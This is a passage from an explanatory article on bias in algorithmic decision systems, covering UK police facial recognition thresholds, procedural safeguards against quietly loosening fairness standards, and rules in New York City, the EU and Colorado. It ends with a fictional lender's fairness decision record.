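3. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.
4. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The Home Office made the test results public in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

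Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the gap between Black and white women was at least 9.8 points.

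More recent figures also suggest that the threshold is low. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Were the lost leads real?

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share returning a possible match means 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. The dispute should depend on how many of those matches were correct, which the figures don't show.

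In the laboratory's test, even the highest threshold kept about 92% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved the same way, at most four or five of the 42 searches lost in every 100 would have contained the right person. But if most real probe images are poor, many of the lost matches may have been correct. The police could have checked this by rerunning, at both settings, the searches from a few hundred cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

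The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council did not take the decision lightly and made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The police argument has some merit, because an operator can reject a bad match in moments, while a missed match may leave a violent offender unidentified. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches.

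That defence depends on human review, which the laboratory did not test. False matches are hard for reviewers to spot because they are among the closest lookalikes in 19 million photographs. Review can also spare many innocent people without changing the ratio between the groups, if reviewers reject the same share of false matches in each group.

The police inspectorate found in November 2026 that review sometimes fails. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Parliament's research office, POST, links retrospective face searching to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A count of wrongful arrests leaves out people whom police questioned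 and then released. When an MP asked for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones (2026) gave none and said the inspectorate would look at whether the bias had affected people.

Critics object to the trade-off itself. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, said police seemed to have deployed the software "without adequate safeguards".

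Fussey's word "inconvenience" understates the police case, since a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified. But the police accepted a known disparity to catch offenders the higher threshold would have missed, and they have not shown how many there were. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell which column of the laboratory's table applies.

### Live facial recognition

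In live systems, by contrast, cameras scan faces in a public place and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people, and officers nearby may stop anyone who matches. A false match harms the passer-by. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says Metropolitan Police officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match.

The police have been much more open about these thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the Metropolitan Police's live system, which uses NEC software. The laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64, and the Home Office has adopted it, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, after an earlier minimum of 0.60, and South Wales Police also uses 0.64. The Metropolitan Police says the laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity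 and gender at these settings.

Essex Police chose a threshold of 55 for software from another company, Corsight. Each company's software has its own scale, so this threshold is not necessarily more lenient. Essex paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

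A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal error rates when few people were tested. The laboratory's volunteers, first recruited for the 2023 work, included 60 Black women and 82 white women. If the software falsely matched three of the Black women and none of the white women, the rates would be 5% and 0%, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the laboratory would have to report no significant difference.

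Taking more pictures of each volunteer helps only a little, because a woman who resembles someone in the database will tend to produce false matches in picture after picture. Even a test with no false matches would leave some doubt, because if one Black woman in 50 had such a lookalike, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 60 volunteers did.

POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts are too few to compare false alerts across ethnic groups.

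### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office is responding to the bias in the national database with new software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software found every correct match and returned no false ones at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on its own scale. The laboratory used the same volunteers and almost the same custody photographs as in its earlier test, so the doubts about image quality, database size and sample size still apply.

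If police found that poor CCTV images scored below that range, they might lower the threshold to recover leads, and a gap between groups could return. At a threshold of 2,010, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory reported that the differences among the six groups of sex and ethnicity were not significant (p = 0.068). In its Cognitec report, however, it had compared women with men within each ethnic group. The same comparison here, using the published standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for Black women and Black men. Making more comparisons raises the chance of a fluke, so this is weak evidence of bias, but it shows that the choice of test can affect whether a difference is significant.

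The new software still looks like a clear improvement. At a setting with an overall false match rate of 2%, its rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, compared with 9.9% and 0.1% for Cognitec's software at an overall rate of 2.7%. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database runs a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times, so a cheaper upgrade may also have been possible.

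In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to start testing the Idemia software early in 2026. In late March 2026, Jones said the trial would take place "in the coming months" and decisions about a wider rollout would follow. The Home Office does not appear to have announced a switch by early December. The inspectorate's November report still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

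The ICO also found problems in 2026. It audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, including checking systems for accuracy and bias (Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists several). Compliance was worse for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

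When POST reviewed the rules in April, Britain had no statute specifically for police facial recognition, and the police still decided the national threshold themselves. On 4 November, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog.

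## Procedures for catching bad choices

British police raised their face-matching threshold and lowered it again the next month, and outsiders found out only because journalists obtained internal documents. Most proposed safeguards are meant to make such decisions public, or to stop an operator from changing them when the results are inconvenient. They apply at different points in a system's life, and each misses errors that another might catch.

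### Before the first test

An operator can start by writing down why it checks some attributes and not others, and why it allows a gap of a certain size. This exposes choices that nobody made deliberately, such as a 0.8 limit that came with a software toolkit. It also lets outsiders find mistakes if the reasons are published. The DWP published its reason on nationality, for instance, so anyone can see that it misread the Equality Act, but the department had already relied on that reading in its assessment. Written reasons help only if somebody reads them and can make the operator respond.

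Consultation can reveal harms and attributes that the designers missed. Amsterdam's Participation Council got age removed from the model, but its larger objection, to screening everyone, changed nothing. The project was about two years old when the council saw the plan, and dropping it would already have been awkward. Applicants know what an investigation is like, but they can't see which groups a model flags most often. A council of 15 people could hardly have discovered the higher false positive rate for parents by comparing experiences.

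The operator should then commit to its groups, metric, tolerance and response to failure before it sees any results. Otherwise it can keep looking until it finds a combination that passes. Suppose an unfair system has a 10% chance of passing any one evaluation. If the operator can choose among 28 independent evaluations, as many as Simson, Pfisterer and Kern ran on each model, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one pass. Real evaluations overlap, so the actual chance would be lower but still substantial.

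Setting a limit early can also lock in a bad one. Meta's settlement counts impressions instead of people, for example, and Amsterdam demanded a certainty that no pilot could provide. Before committing to a limit, an operator needs to check that there will be enough people in each group to apply it.

### Would three principles settle the tolerance?

Wu and colleagues offer three "pillars" to guide all these choices. Suppose a lender uses them to choose a tolerance of two, five or eight percentage points.

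The first pillar is need-based decisions, which means the right definition of fairness depends on the setting. If past data are biased against a group, separate thresholds may help correct for that bias. If the data represent every group fairly, one threshold for everybody may be best. This helps the lender choose a method, but not choose among the three numbers.

The next pillar, transparency and accountability, requires the lender to tell the people affected, in language they can follow, how it pursued fairness and what it gave up. The lender could do this equally well with a tolerance of two points or eight.

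The last pillar, narrow tailoring, comes closest to settling the matter. It requires a precise definition of unfairness for one particular problem, backed by that problem's history. Wu and colleagues fear that developers will otherwise use a vague idea of fairness to justify arbitrary changes. They suggest that a southern university that discriminated against Black applicants until the 1970s should have a different model from a historically Black college, and that a longer history of discrimination may justify a larger adjustment.

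A lender with a bad record should therefore choose a smaller tolerance, but the principle doesn't determine whether 20 years of unfair refusals should reduce it from five points to four or to one. Narrow tailoring, however, favours a larger tolerance. Wu and colleagues want operators to be conservative with adjustments, partly to keep public trust and partly because they are expected under US law to try race-neutral options first.

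A lender that copied a five-point tolerance from somewhere without a reason would not satisfy the pillars. The 5% in the paper is only an illustration. If the lender had published a careful history in support of both two points and eight, the pillars would give it no basis for choosing between them. It would get further by working out what each tolerance costs and how many people the remaining gap affects.

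### Testing beyond the list

A mitigation can worsen results for a group that nobody listed as protected, as Amsterdam's did for parents. The simplest check is to repeat the existing test on every other characteristic in the data, but it misses groups that nobody has thought to define.

An automated search can help catch a poor choice of protected attributes. A program sorts people into clusters with similar records, and the operator looks for clusters with unusually bad results. Suppose a welfare office wrongly flags 10% of applicants and sorts 10,000 of them into 40 clusters of 250. Chance alone will push about one of those clusters to 14% or more, so the office needs to check high rates against a second set of applicants that it kept out of the search. If a cluster made up mostly of recently separated parents has a rate of 18% in the search and 17% in the second set, the problem is probably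 real. If another cluster's rate drops from 14% to 10%, the higher rate was probably due to chance.

The search doesn't require data on ethnicity or religion, so an office that doesn't hold such data can still use it. But it will miss disabled people if nothing in their records sets them apart, and some clusters will have no recognisable description. Kearns and colleagues' Auditor and Meta's MCGrad also search for badly served groups, but in a different way. Their published tests mainly use research data and measure the quality of predictions, so they are weak evidence that a search would help a welfare office.

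To catch levelling down, the operator should also report each group's actual results before and after any mitigation, alongside the gap between groups. Narla's adjusted loan model had a ratio of 0.973 between income groups, and only the absolute figures showed that predicted defaults had risen from under 4% to about 40%. The coverage figures that Guidehouse checked for Meta could not show the loss of reach that outside researchers later measured. Because publishing the figures does not oblige the operator to act on them, the operator also needs a floor for each group or a limit on how much any group may lose.

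### What a metric cannot justify

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined fairness metrics in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on the university's news site Cursor, summarises the report. Weerts argues that a metric can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects, but cannot determine whether the difference is justified, which population to compare, or what happens to the women the algorithm rejects.

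Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants because it gives weight to a lifting test. The employer may be able to justify this 15-point gap if the job is to move heavy crates that no machine can lift, but not if it is an office job.

Weerts is also sceptical of mitigation that only adds a constraint to a model's objective. She says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers. For instance, a firm could do this by selecting women at random, which would do little for qualified women.

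People rarely ask for a justification of a gap they don't know about. Amsterdam, for example, measured its caseworkers' bias against women only when it needed a comparison for the model. This is a reason to measure gaps, and it doesn't really contradict Weerts, who helped nearly 30 Dutch organisations write a voluntary guideline on how to use these methods properly. She objects to treating the measurement as a final judgement of whether a system is fair. A gap should start an inquiry, and a small gap shouldn't end one if the system harms people for no good reason.

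Amsterdam's first test found a gap before the model had affected anyone, so she goes too far in saying that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred, although a court may need a victim. The institute advises having at least a lawyer, an expert in the field and a data scientist analyse the system together. That could help with the lifting test, because the data scientist would find the gap and the expert would know whether the job involves lifting crates.

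### Pilots, audits and later changes

Some problems appear only in live use, as when Amsterdam's corrected model showed new gaps in its pilot. A stopping rule specifies in advance which results would end the trial. It needs three outcomes (pass, fail and inconclusive) because a small pilot will often be inconclusive. With 800 people per group, a wrongful-flag rate near 15% and a five-point limit on the gap between groups, the measured gap must be under about 1.5 points to show that the true gap is within the limit. Even a model with no true gap would have only about a 60% chance of meeting that threshold.

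Checking a pilot's results repeatedly makes a fair model more likely to fail. If an operator looks five times and stops at the first statistically significant gap, a fair model has about a 14% chance of failing instead of 5%. An operator could also keep extending the pilot until the model passes, so the pilot needs a fixed end date. It also needs something to compare the model with, which the operator could get by randomly sending half of the cases through the old process.

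An independent auditor can catch problems that the operator doesn't want to find, but can't always make the operator act on them, as Relman Colfax's dispute with Upstart showed. Access to data matters as much as independence, since Meta's reviewer could check only the totals that Meta supplied.

Finally, the operator should record a reason for every later change to a threshold, metric or list of attributes, along with the results under both the old and new settings, so that reviewers can tell when a standard has been quietly loosened. Such a log would have prompted someone at the DWP to explain why nationality stopped counting as a protected characteristic between its 2024 and 2025 analyses. The explanation might still have been poor, and people outside the organisation benefit only if they can see the log.

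### New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, employers can't use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

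The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so the audit could catch a system that fails only Black women. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that traced these omissions partly to industry lobbying. The law takes its categories from the workforce reports that larger employers file with the EEOC. The commission has proposed abolishing those reports. If it does, the city may have to write its own list.

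For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. A group's "impact ratio" is its rate divided by the highest group rate.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33.

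#### Small groups and missing people

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that this follows the federal Uniform Guidelines. The audit summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the group and the group's selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

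Two worked examples in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* show why a percentage is a poor cut-off. In one, a tool assesses 2,571 people of known sex and ethnicity. Of 14 combined groups, only Native American women have a ratio below four-fifths, at 0.79. The auditor could leave them out because there are only 17 of them, or 0.7% of the total. That would be defensible, since selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90. In the other example, there are only 168 applicants, so the auditor must include a group of four people because it makes up 2.4% of the total. The rule works just as badly for large samples. If a vendor pooled a million applications, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000 people, even though the margin of error on its selection rate would be under one percentage point.

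People who don't state their sex or ethnicity are a bigger problem. The larger example leaves out 250 of them and gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If 100 of the 250 were Black and the tool had selected 20 of those 100, the ratio would fall to about 0.75, assuming the rate for white applicants stayed the same. Gerchick and colleagues found that many real tools could fall below four-fifths once such people were counted. Auditors can't estimate the missing data with a method such as BISG, because the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) bars inferred demographic data.

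The same guidance lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers, even ones hiring for different kinds of jobs, if that employer contributed data itself or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics showed how pooled averages can hide much lower ratios in particular positions.

#### No pass mark and few audits

The law sets no pass mark and requires no action after a bad result. In the city's smaller example, Asian women score above the median a third as often as the highest-scoring groups, yet this law would let the employer keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a published ratio of 0.33 might lead to a lawsuit.

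That gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not hire in New York, and not every tracking program scores or ranks people. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. If an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Earlier researchers named this "null compliance". They had collected 13 audit reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. These favorable results may not be representative, because employers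 with worse results had the most to gain by deciding that the law didn't apply to them.

The city keeps no central register of audits. Some employers and auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the last, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool is getting better or worse. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format and permanent copies.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of the law was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

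### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act will require more than New York does, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, what they will do if something goes wrong and how people will oversee it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software doesn't have to do this assessment.

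Describing who might be affected could lead a welfare office to consider parents before it builds anything. But neither article names a fairness metric or a tolerance, so an operator could comply with both and still tolerate a gap of 15 points. Tim Peute of the Dutch human rights institute, one of the authorities protecting fundamental rights under the Act, told Cursor that regulators may need to consider the wider context as well as measured bias.

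The rules for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) came into force days earlier and postponed them. The new date for those uses is 2 December 2027, according to NetLaw's *The EU’s AI Act Is Already Changing*, and the impact assessment is postponed along with the other duties.

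### Colorado's retreat from testing

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that drops this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. An operator must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the evidence and the power to overturn the decision, and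 may not simply defer to the software.

The law requires neither a bias test nor an impact assessment. Individual rights can't replace these, because a refused applicant learns about only one decision. If a lender wrongly refuses 12% of one group and 6% of another, no single notice will show the difference, and a human reviewer who sees one file at a time may not notice it either. The law also excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover Meta's housing ads, and it exempts some fraud prevention systems.

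The law's record-keeping rules are more useful. Developers must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years, and deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance. State discrimination law still applies, so someone who sues could use these records to help show which version of a model refused them. But the law doesn't require developers to log the reason for a change.

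The attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and has to adopt final ones by 1 January 2027. Jordan Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

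California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, give employers a reason to test their tools. A business must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. According to Zweifel-Keegan, some hiring and admissions tools are exempt if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer will find it hard to show that its tool qualifies without measuring the tool's results by group.

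### A decision record

None of these laws requires an operator to put all its choices in one place. The record below does so for a fictional British lender that is replacing its loan model, using invented figures. Another lender could look at the same costs and accept a gap of one point or five, but anyone who disagreed with this lender could see what it had decided and why.

| Item | Decision and reason |
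|---|---|
| System | Scores 60,000 personal loan applications a year. The current model approves 62% of white applicants and 53% of Black applicants. |
| Attributes checked | Sex, ethnicity, age and disability. We added disability after a debt charity and a panel of refused applicants asked for it. |
| Attributes not checked | The other five Equality Act characteristics, because too few applicants answer the questions. We will review this each January. |
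| Groups | Census ethnic categories, unmerged, and five fixed age bands. We publish small groups with their margins of error, and compare people who skip the equality questions with those who answer. |
| Metric | Approval rate among everyone who completes an application. We can't measure wrongful refusals, because we never see whether people we refuse would have repaid. |
| Tolerance | No group may be more than six points below the highest. We accept three points of real inequality and allow three for measurement error, to be cut as data accumulate. |
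| Reason for the tolerance | Narrowing the ethnic gap from nine points to three would add about 45 defaults a year, and closing it completely would add about 160. A three-point gap means refusing about 90 Black applicants a year whom we would approve at the white rate. |
| Floor | No group's approval rate may fall by more than one point. |
| Unlisted groups | Parents, renters and people with irregular incomes, plus a cluster search that we confirm on separate data. |
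| Test | Two years of past applications. The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap is below six points and fails if it is all above. Otherwise the result is undecided, and we don't launch. |
| Pilot | Three months, on a random half of applications. It will include too few Black applicants to confirm the six-point limit, so it can catch only a large reversal. We check once, at the end, and stop if the ethnic gap exceeds 13 points. |
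| If the model fails | We don't launch it. The current model also exceeds the limit, so we retire it by 31 December either way. |
| Audit | An outside statistician receives individual records without names, not just totals, and publishes the full report. |
| Changes | 3 May: the first test measured a gap of 5.1 points (3.3 to 6.9), so the result was undecided. The sales team asked for an eight-point limit. Refused, because nothing had changed about the costs or the people affected. |
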